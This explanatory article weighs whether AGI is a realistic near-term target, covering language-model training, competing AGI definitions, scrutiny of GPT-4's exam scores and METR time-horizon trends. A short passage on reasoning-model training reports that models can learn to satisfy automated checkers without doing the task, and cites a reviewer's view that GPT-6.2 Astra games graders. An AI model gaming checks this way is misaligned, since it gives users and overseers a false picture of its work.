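# Is artificial general intelligence a realistic near-term target? The debate since ChatGPT and GPT-4

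## What ChatGPT and GPT-4 are, and what artificial general intelligence means

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers that learns from a very large collection of text to predict what comes next. GPT-4 is one such model, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and offered to ChatGPT's paying users. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that matches people across most or all intellectual tasks.

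Researchers had argued about AGI for decades, mostly at the edge of their field. ChatGPT and GPT-4 made the debate more practical because they could draft letters, explain legal terms and write working computer code without being programmed for each task. People now argued about whether systems built in much the same way could match humans at most intellectual work, and whether they could do so within about five years. ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recalled in December 2026 that most people still believed AI was out of reach when ChatGPT came out.

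### How a language model learns

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After the text "The train left at 9:40 and the journey took 35 minutes, so it arrived at 10:", a good model puts most of the probability on "15", while a poor one spreads it over many numbers. To write a longer passage, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

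The model acquires its probabilities in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Developers feed it web pages, books and computer code, and at every position the training program checks the probability the model gave to the token that comes next in the text. The error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If the next token is "15" and the model gave it a probability of 0.05, the error is about 3.0; at 0.8 it is about 0.22. The program then adjusts the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) slightly to lower the error, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

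The train example does not explicitly ask for arithmetic, but a model that can add will make a smaller error there than one that cannot. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that predicting the next word requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and that a machine that masters language also gains a much broader ability. Patients with brain damage can lose their speech and still do mathematics or play chess, so his claim has to rest on how the models behave rather than on an analogy with the brain. A model can also lower its error by memorising a great many similar sentences. A low error alone does not reveal how much of it comes from memorising and how much from broader ability, and much of the later dispute is about that.

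A pretrained model continues text, which may not be what the user wants. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because questions on the web often come in lists. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI dealt with this in GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to a sample of prompts (the requests that users type), and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This step, called instruction tuning, used only about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a separate "reward model" that predicts which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the language model answered more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training program made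 high-scoring answers more likely. The procedure with rankings and scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. On tasks where answers should draw only on text supplied by the user, the share of answers with invented information fell from 41% to 21%. The extra training used very little data compared with pretraining, so it probably did more to make existing abilities easier to use than to create new ones. It also aimed for answers that contractors liked, which are not necessarily true. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT still made up facts and could miss a false premise in a question. The tuning also lowered scores on some standard language tests at first.

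Since late 2024, when OpenAI released a model named o1, developers have relied heavily on a further stage of training. They collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or coding tasks with tests. The model writes out many attempts, including the intermediate steps. The program checks the attempts, and training makes the steps in the successful ones more likely. Because no person has to rate the attempts, developers can use a very large number of problems. A model trained this way is called a reasoning model, and OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) places such models at the core of the improvements of the last two years.

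The method suits algebra, where a checker is easy to write, better than business planning, where one is hard to write. A model can also learn to satisfy the checker without doing the job. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models in a newsletter under the name thezvi, makes a similar complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading model of November 2026. He thinks it solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted, and that it is good at producing output that automated graders score highly. This is one reviewer's impression, combined with user reports he gathered, and several of those users, including mathematicians, were delighted with the model.

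### From GPT-3.5 to the models of December 2026

OpenAI finished training GPT-3.5, a series of improved models based on GPT-3, in early 2022. ChatGPT, which opened to the public on 30 November 2022, was a GPT-3.5 model further tuned for conversation by much the same method as InstructGPT. GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023. It was much more capable and could take images as input. OpenAI did not publish its size or training data.

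GPT-4 predates the training stage that uses problems with checkable answers. A comparison between GPT-4 and a 2026 model therefore combines at least two changes, a better pretrained model and a new kind of training on top of it. This matters when asking whether "systems like GPT-4" can reach AGI, because those systems have changed.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 and GPT-6 in early September 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Astra's nearest rivals came out the same month. The American company Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, which it calls its most powerful model (*The latest AI news we announced in November 2026*, 2026). Astra and Fable are tied on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles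 from many tests, according to thezvi.

### Three definitions of AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is older than the companies that now use it. Musser traces it to researchers who wanted to return to building "real thinking machines", as one of them, Ben Goertzel, puts it, after AI had fallen out of favour in the 1990s. Their goal was generality, and they saw human-level ability as an arbitrary milestone. Generality is distinct from ability, since a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the early language models were general but not very good. Many people now use AGI to mean a machine that is both general and better than any human.

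OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a demanding standard because the system must outperform people without constant supervision, though "most" allows for some failures. It is unclear whether plumbing and nursing count, and many people who use the definition assume, without saying so, that it covers only work a person can do at a computer.

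Another tradition defines AGI by cognitive ability. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has described it as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" (quoted in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, 2026). In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set a more exact standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide it into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, reading and writing, and long-term memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, where 100% would be AGI. The researchers say the score measures human-level ability and does not directly predict how much work AI will automate. Their definition also does not require the autonomy that OpenAI's charter does. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues' definition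 leaves unclear whether a system that performs only when prompted would qualify.

The remaining view judges a system by how it learns rather than by what it can already do. The computer scientist François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its starting knowledge and amount of practice. If two programs play a game equally well, one after a million rounds and the other after ten, the second is far more intelligent by this definition. *AI Must Embrace Specialization* similarly proposes measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. It rejects the cognitive definitions partly because human cognition is itself not very general. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, has a similar standard in mind when he tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have, and would learn and reason much better.

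Suppose a company trains a system on detailed records of nearly every occupation. The system does most paid work better than the people who do it now, and it runs for weeks without supervision. But it learns nothing on the job and starts every morning with the same parameters. When a client wants a kind of work the records didn't cover, the company has to gather thousands of examples and retrain the system for a month.

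This system is AGI by OpenAI's definition, since it outperforms people at most economically valuable work and does so on its own. It is not AGI by the cognitive definition, because human minds can learn new things and retain them, and the system would score zero on long-term memory storage, which makes up a tenth of the scale used by Hendrycks and colleagues. It does worst by the skill-acquisition definition, because a human trainee could learn the new work in a week from a handful of examples. The first verdict is the most relevant to the future of office employment, while the last is much more informative about whether the system could handle a problem that no one has met before.

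The gap in memory is plausible. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, which stop at GPT-5. People already disagree in this way about a single model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide about Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

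### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

A finished model is a set of files that hold its parameters, also called weights. Anyone who has the files can run the model, study it and train it further.

The developer of a closed model keeps the model's files, and customers send requests to its servers. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are closed, as are the other main November 2026 releases listed in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). These include Qwen4-Max from the Chinese company Alibaba, which had offered many of its earlier models for download. Keeping the files lets a developer retain control of a model after release. Anthropic, for instance, sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2.

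The developer of an open-weight model loses that control on the day of release. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the parameters, run them privately and retrain them, even to remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the files. A recent example is Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral. Mistral itself ranks the model among the world's strongest open-weight systems, according to International Business Times' *Mistral Unveils Massive New AI Model* (2026). Amazon has also released an open-weight model, according to Shivam's *AI in 2026* (2026).

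Press reports and companies often call such models "open source", even though the weights alone are not enough to recreate a model. In the strict sense, an open-source model also comes with its training code and its data, or at least a full account of the data. The Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, meet that standard. Anyone using these materials to recreate a model would still need the computing power to train it.

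### Three questions inside the larger one

Whether AGI is a realistic near-term target depends on three things that people often argue about as if they were one.

Whether present methods can reach AGI may depend on what "present methods" means. The phrase may mean pretraining on ever more text with ever more computing power, where researchers have measured regularities known as scaling laws. It may instead mean the whole sequence of training stages, up to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked. A person can consistently think pretraining alone is hopeless and the whole sequence is promising.

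Someone who thinks the methods are sufficient may still expect artificial general intelligence to take decades, because chips and electricity could run short or the last few human abilities could prove much the hardest to match. The timing also depends on the definition, as the example of the imagined system that never learns on the job shows.

If only a few companies with closed models are close to building artificial general intelligence, their decisions and those of their governments could strongly affect when it arrives. But a pause by those companies might delay it by little more than a few months if developers of open-weight models can follow that closely behind.

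## What GPT-4 was claimed to show in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a technical report and a long list of exam results. That month, researchers at Microsoft described the model as an early form of AGI, and an open letter called for laboratories to stop training anything stronger. Both relied on claims about what GPT-4 could do, many of which researchers have since had time to check.

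### The exam results

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) claimed "human-level performance" on various professional and academic tests, but conceded that the model was less capable than people in many real-world situations. OpenAI withheld the model's size and training method, so the test scores made up much of the public evidence.

OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-4 on recent past exam papers or practice papers from commercial study guides. They put a few solved examples before the multiple-choice questions and hired graders to mark the formal essays. They converted the marks to each exam's own scale and estimated the percentile of a human candidate with that score. A result at the 88th percentile means about 88% of candidates scored lower. OpenAI did not train GPT-4 specifically for these exams.

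| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (licence to practise law) | 298 of 400, about 90th percentile | 213, about 10th |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 163, about 88th | 149, about 40th |
| GRE Verbal (graduate school admission) | 169 of 170, about 99th | 154, about 63rd |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6, about 54th | 4 of 6, about 54th |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 87 of 150, 99th or higher | 43, 31st–33rd |
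| AP Calculus BC (advanced school exam) | 4 of 5, 43rd–59th | 1 of 5, 0–7th |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5, 8th–22nd | 2 of 5, 8th–22nd |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 30 of 150, 6th–12th | 36 of 150, 10th–19th |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | rating 392, below 5th | rating 260, below 5th |

The gains over GPT-3.5 were uneven. Essay writing did not improve on these measures. GPT-4 got 5 of 25 questions right on the AMC 10, the expected score from guessing among five options, and 10 of 25 on the AMC 12, a contest for older pupils.

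A less famous result, which bears more directly on AGI, is that GPT-4 did almost as well on the multiple-choice questions before human feedback as after it. OpenAI reported an average of 73.7% for the version that had only been through pretraining and 74.0% for the finished model. So the exam ability came almost wholly from learning to predict text. OpenAI had also accurately forecast GPT-4's final prediction error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. People who expected larger pretraining runs to keep producing better models could cite both findings.

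### The bar exam

Many American states use the Uniform Bar Exam to license lawyers. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half from six essays and two practical exercises. The usual pass mark is 270. In December 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* reported that GPT-3.5 did much better than chance on the multiple-choice half but trailed human candidates by about 17%.

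Three months later, a team from Stanford's centre for legal informatics and the company Casetext tested GPT-4 on the whole bar exam and announced "a watershed moment", according to Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023). Casetext sells legal technology and its co-founder was on the team, so the testers had a commercial interest in a good result. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* gives the score as 297, a point below OpenAI's figure and well above the 273 that Arizona requires.

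OpenAI told the public that GPT-4's bar exam score put it in the top 10% of candidates. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find the source of that figure. The body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its own. The testers mentioned in a footnote that they had used a chart from a recent sitting. The best-known charts come from Illinois, and the one for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than candidates in general. On the Illinois chart for July, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

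The July figure still includes some people retaking the exam. No chart exists for first-time candidates alone, so Martínez estimated one by assuming that their scores follow a normal distribution. Their average on the multiple-choice half was 143.8, according to official data. Examiners scale the written half to match, so the average for the whole exam is μ = 287.6. To find the standard deviation, σ, he used New York's pass mark, x, and the share of first-time candidates who score below it. In a normal distribution, that share determines z, the number of standard deviations between the pass mark and the average, so σ = (x − μ)/z. His percentiles imply a σ of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is therefore about (298 − 287.6)/35 = 0.3 standard deviations above average, higher than about 62% of first-time candidates.

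Comparing GPT-4 with people who become lawyers means excluding candidates who fail the bar exam. About 62% of first-time candidates score below GPT-4, including the roughly 31% who fail by scoring below 270. Of the 69% who pass, about 45% (31/69) score below GPT-4. The article's abstract gives 48%, but the figures in its tables give 45%.

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
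|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The grading of the written half also casts some doubt on the score itself. Official graders train on a detailed rubric and practise on a common set of essays until their marks agree. The testers were lawyers without that training. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample "good" answers from Maryland whose marks were unpublished, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. They later sent blinded samples to independent lawyers, who gave equal or higher marks, though apparently without a rubric either.

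The multiple-choice result held up much better. When Martínez reran the test, GPT-4 got 75.6% of answers right, against 75.7% in the original. He also found that the score depended a good deal on the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% with a bare instruction to answer the question and 79.5% with worked examples and a tailored set-up. Those scores correspond to the 70th and 95th percentiles among July candidates, so any single percentile for GPT-4 partly reflects how it was prompted.

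The original researchers reject his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Later legal AI research has taken it up, and *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) cites his figures as a reason to test more systematically. His case against the 90th percentile looks strong because it depends only on February candidates being unusual. GPT-4 still passed, scoring 28 points above the usual passing mark, and his case does little to reduce its improvement over GPT-3.5. Among first-time candidates, he puts GPT-3.5 at the 2nd percentile and GPT-4 at the 62nd. That jump of 60 percentile points between successive models is still remarkable, and the rate of improvement matters more to a forecast of AGI than GPT-4's exact rank among lawyers.

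### "Sparks" of AGI

Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, made the boldest claim in a paper titled *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They found GPT-4's results "strikingly close to human-level performance" and concluded that it could reasonably count as an early, incomplete version of AGI (Baum and Villasenor, 2023, *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?*). Their evidence consisted mostly of demonstrations. With early access to GPT-4, they gave it new and difficult tasks in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology, without special prompting. They also recorded faults, such as that GPT-4 often contradicted what it had just written when they asked it to explain an answer.

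The claim depends heavily on the definition of AGI. Bubeck and colleagues required reasoning, planning and the ability to learn from experience, all at or above human level. OpenAI listed as a limitation that GPT-4 "does not learn from its experience", so it lacked one of the three named abilities and could count at most as an "incomplete" AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and Baum and Villasenor thought that current systems were nowhere near meeting that definition. They pointed out that the most common American jobs, such as cashier and labourer, require physical as well as intellectual work. People who apply the charter only to computer work would discount that point, but they would find it harder to discount the frequent failures of add-ons meant to let GPT-4 pursue a goal by itself.

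Outsiders also had trouble checking the claim because they could use the GPT-4 that OpenAI released, but not the earlier version that Microsoft's researchers had tried, and OpenAI had changed the model's behaviour in between. Critics also objected to handpicked examples. The Codeforces result shows how much the choice of example can matter. OpenAI simulated ten contests a hundred times each, and GPT-4 solved no problems in about half of the simulations. Its average rating was 392, but in its best contest it reached about 1300.

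Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University accused big companies of "co-opting the research paper format into P.R. pitches". Microsoft had an interest in the conclusion, though that doesn't make the conclusion wrong. GPT-4 later scored 27% on the AGI scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, which fits "early" and "incomplete" quite well. The score would fit equally well if the last parts of the scale required a different kind of system.

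### Had GPT-4 seen the questions before?

If an exam question and its answer appear in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model may repeat the answer without being able to solve the problem. OpenAI checked for this by taking three random 50-character strings from each question and searching the training data for exact matches. It then removed the matching questions and rescored the exam.

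The search found no matches for the bar exam, but it flagged 39% of the LSAT questions and both GRE writing tasks. Removing the flagged questions usually made little difference. On the LSAT, GPT-4 did worse on the flagged questions (64%) than on the rest (84%). OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect overall.

OpenAI acknowledged that its check, an exact search, would miss a question that a website had reworded slightly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argued in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that OpenAI may have broken the cardinal rule of machine learning by testing on its training data. The best evidence for this concern came from programming problems. Most of GPT-4's training text dates from before September 2021. When researchers sorted Codeforces problems by date, GPT-4's success rate dropped steeply for problems published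 after that month, whether they were easy or hard. The date should hardly have mattered if GPT-4 had been solving the older problems purely by reasoning.

The best evidence that GPT-4 did more than recall memorized questions comes from an exam written after its release. New questions for JEE Advanced, an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, came out on 4 June 2023. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) reports that GPT-4 earned 49 of 229 marks on the 65 questions without images. The researchers scaled this up to 77 of 360, assuming that the image questions were equally hard. That score would place GPT-4 between the 80th and 90th percentile of candidates, though it is only about a fifth of the marks, because the exam is so hard that most candidates score even lower.

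So contamination probably inflated some of GPT-4's scores, especially in programming, but it probably doesn't explain the model's general ability to pass exams. Test designers have since started using new questions. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), for example, keeps adding problems from recent contests so that models are less likely to have been trained on them.

### Performance and competence

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and entrepreneur, thought that people were drawing the wrong conclusion from GPT-4's exam results, even if it had never seen the questions. In judging systems like ChatGPT, he said, we often "mistake performance for competence". When a person passes the bar exam, we assume that they can also notice when a client leaves something out, or admit that a question is beyond them. The exam doesn't test these abilities directly, but it works as a licence because people who can pass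 it tend to have them. A language model may be able to pass without them.

Narayanan and Kapoor considered this a bigger problem than contamination. VentureBeat's *Why exams intended for humans might not be good benchmarks for GPT-4* makes the same case, that models acquire and use knowledge in ways often incompatible with how people do. In law, Martínez added that GPT-4 in effect takes a closed-book exam with the book open, and that multiple-choice questions bear little resemblance to a lawyer's work. He considered the essays closest to that work, and GPT-4 did worse on them than on the multiple-choice questions. None of these criticisms depends on the stronger "stochastic parrots" argument, which holds that language models only recombine text without understanding it.

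GPT-4's record gives the objection some support. It scored near the top in GRE Verbal and near the bottom in AP English Literature. OpenAI admitted that the model made simple reasoning errors that seemed inconsistent with its competence in other areas. One test question asked for the surname of an American guitarist and singer called Elvis who was the son of an actor. GPT-4 chose Presley, whose father was not an actor, instead of Perkins. On ConceptARC, a set of puzzles about abstract patterns, GPT-4 scored below 33% in every category, while people scored at least 91%. Sam Bowman, an AI researcher who was not involved in the test, replied that the puzzles are visual and GPT-4 is a language model, so the result might not reflect a lack of abstract reasoning.

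Other evidence pointed the other way. Although MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* argues for the conclusion in its title, it also reports that the psychologist Taylor Webb found GPT-3 beat a group of undergraduates on some tests of reasoning by analogy, an ability nobody had built into the model. GPT-4's gains also extended beyond exams. OpenAI showed human raters GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's answers to 5,214 requests from real users, without telling them which model had written which, and they preferred GPT-4's answer for 70% of the requests.

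Brooks's objection is most useful when it leads to predictions that researchers can test. If GPT-4 performs without competence, it should fail on tasks close to those it handles well. The AMC 10 and ConceptARC results are arguably examples of such failures. But if no performance of any kind could ever count as competence, the objection is no help in predicting what the next model will be able to do.

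### How researchers divided

IEEE Spectrum's *The AI Apocalypse*, a scorecard from the summer of 2023, set out the views of 22 prominent figures on language models, AGI and the risk of catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, took GPT-4 as a clear sign that AGI was imminent. Brooks said we were no closer to it than 30 years earlier. The magazine's editors chose the people and assigned their positions based on public statements, so the scorecard shows how far apart the views were, but not how many researchers held each one.

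Views about AGI also did not always match views about danger. About a week after GPT-4's release, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked all laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The letter stated that AI systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks and cited the "sparks" paper. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models. The letter also cited propaganda and the loss of jobs, so a signature is poor evidence that the signer expected AGI soon.

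The Institute suggested measuring a system's power by the computation used to train it, but OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4, so no other laboratory could tell exactly where the GPT-4 threshold was. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause, and said that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5. Yudkowsky thought the letter too weak and wanted an indefinite halt. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on AI ethics, and others called the letter sensationalist and said it distracted from existing harms. No pause followed, but according to IEEE Spectrum the letter caught the general public's attention.

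### What GPT-4 could not do, and what later models can

Newer models have largely overcome GPT-4's weakness in programming contests. In December 2024 OpenAI claimed a Codeforces rating of 2727 for o3, one of its reasoning models, against GPT-4's 392. raoxj (2024) objected in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models*, a post on the Codeforces site, that OpenAI had published very little about how it computes such ratings. GPT-4's figure is also odd because it is an average, lowered by the many simulations in which the model solved nothing. The exact gap is therefore uncertain, but even GPT-4's best contest result was more than 1,400 points below the rating claimed for o3.

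By 2025 HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks on which GPT-4 had scored 67%, had also become too easy for newer models, and researchers had moved on to contest problems. Some reports said models were now beating elite human programmers. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, olympiad medallists went through the models' failed programs line by line and described limitations that remained in mid-2025. By November 2026 thezvi was faulting GPT-6.2 Astra for misreading users rather than for failing at hard problems.

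A program can check the answers to contest programming problems, and the jump in performance came with models trained on problems of this kind. GPT-4's exam results had shown how far pretraining could go, but its Codeforces rating showed that pretraining had not been enough for contest programming, where a further stage of training made a very large difference. This supports the view that present methods will keep removing failures, at least where answers are easy to check. It gives much less support to the 2023 argument that larger pretraining runs alone would be enough.

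Developers dealt with some other limits by simpler means. GPT-4 could at first process about 8,000 tokens at a time, or 32,000 in a special version, and OpenAI raised the limit to 128,000 in November 2023. Its training data contained little about events after September 2021, but web browsing in ChatGPT partly made up for this.

Later models have made less progress on learning from experience, and GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage. A longer input lets a model use more information during a task but doesn't change its parameters. Bubeck and colleagues had included learning from experience in their definition of AGI, so on this point GPT-5 was no closer to meeting the definition than GPT-4.

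## The case that AGI is only a few years away

People who expect AGI within a few years mostly argue from a trend. AI systems have become steadily more capable as companies have spent more on building them, and the companies are still spending. So far, no barrier has held for long. GPT-4 did very poorly in programming contests in March 2023, and less than two years later OpenAI claimed an elite rating for o3. If the remaining gap is small relative to this pace, AGI is close. The premise that the gap is small is the hardest to support, because measuring the gap requires a scale that covers both today's systems and AGI.

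### Who expects it, and when

The best-known early version of this argument is *Situational Awareness*, an essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI. He estimated that developers were increasing the computing power used for training about threefold each year, and that better algorithms added a similar factor. He expected further gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as letting a model use tools or work through a problem before answering. He credited the same kinds of progress for the improvement from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, which he compared to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school pupil. Because he expected another improvement of that size by about 2027, he called AGI by then "strikingly plausible". Reasoning models soon supported his prediction that models would improve by working through problems before answering.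 His comparison with schoolchildren was much weaker, since GPT-4 did better than most pupils in some subjects and far worse in others.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In an October 2024 essay, he described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that could work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

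At an Amazon conference in December 2026, Altman said that AI progress had accelerated sharply that year and that he expected it to accelerate again in 2027, as Business Standard (2026) reports. He predicted that what people expect AI to do would have "totally changed" by the end of 2027, and that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. The pace had surprised even him, according to TechRadar's *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (2026). He gave no date for AGI in either account.

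Altman and Amodei run companies that gain when investors and customers believe such forecasts. Altman was speaking as OpenAI and Amazon announced a larger partnership, and Anthropic had just gone public. But the commercial motive doesn't explain everything they say. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) notes that Amodei has called for the technology to slow down. The best evidence for their view comes from outside the companies.

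### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, meaning the time a skilled person takes to do them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script (a small program). A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a trading simulation run up to 30 times faster.

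METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on most of the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. The researchers estimated the lengths of the other 21 tasks themselves.

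An AI agent, meaning a model with software that lets it run commands and see the results, then tries each task about eight times. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. For each agent the researchers fit a curve that gives the probability of success, p, on a task of length t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The fit gives values for the two unknowns, h and β. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 60 minutes and β, with natural logarithms, is 0.86. The agent then has an 80% chance of success on a 12-minute task and a 20% chance on a five-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

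A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI works on them. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

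Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar when reliability is the main problem with these systems. The trend is nearly the same at a higher bar, with the 80% horizon doubling every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. The hired professionals were not very reliable either, and succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on the longer sets of tasks. But METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, to measure a 99% horizon, and nobody has measured the trend for work where one failure in a hundred is too many.

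### From minutes to a working week

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated its time horizons on an enlarged suite of 228 tasks. The table combines those figures with later ones. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the range for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
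| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | no reliable figure |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | no figure available |

The last row comes from METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. The figure is second-hand, from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which attributes it and a doubling time of about 3.6 months to the news site The Information.

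The time horizon grew about 200-fold in the 35 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every four and a half months on average. METR instead calculates doubling times by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. Its estimate in the original paper was 207 days for 2019 to 2025. On the enlarged suite, it is 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. So whether the trend has sped up, and by how much, depends heavily on the start date chosen for the fit.

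METR also examined 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and found that the most common fault was repeating an action that had already failed, which accounted for 12 cases. In 32 failed runs by o1, this happened only twice, even though o1's failures were on harder tasks. This is the kind of improvement people mean when they say that AI systems soon overcome each apparent limit.

Progress has sometimes disappointed people who expect AGI soon. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 fell well short of that. On METR's central estimate, Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later.

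### Extending the line to a working month

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to a horizon of 167 hours, about one month of full-time work. They chose a month partly because new employees often become useful after about that long. An AI that can handle month-long tasks might therefore learn the background to a job as a new employee does.

The 50% horizon must double about 3.8 times to grow from 12 hours to 167 hours (log₂(167/12) = 3.8). Counting from February 2026, the date it reaches 167 hours depends on how long each doubling takes. The 80% horizon would need another 2 to 2.6 doublings to reach 167 hours if it is still four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

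| Doubling time | 50% horizon reaches a month | 80% horizon reaches a month |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | January 2027 | July–August 2027 |
| Four months | May 2027 | January–March 2028 |
| 207 days (trend from 2019 to 2025) | April 2028 | May–September 2029 |

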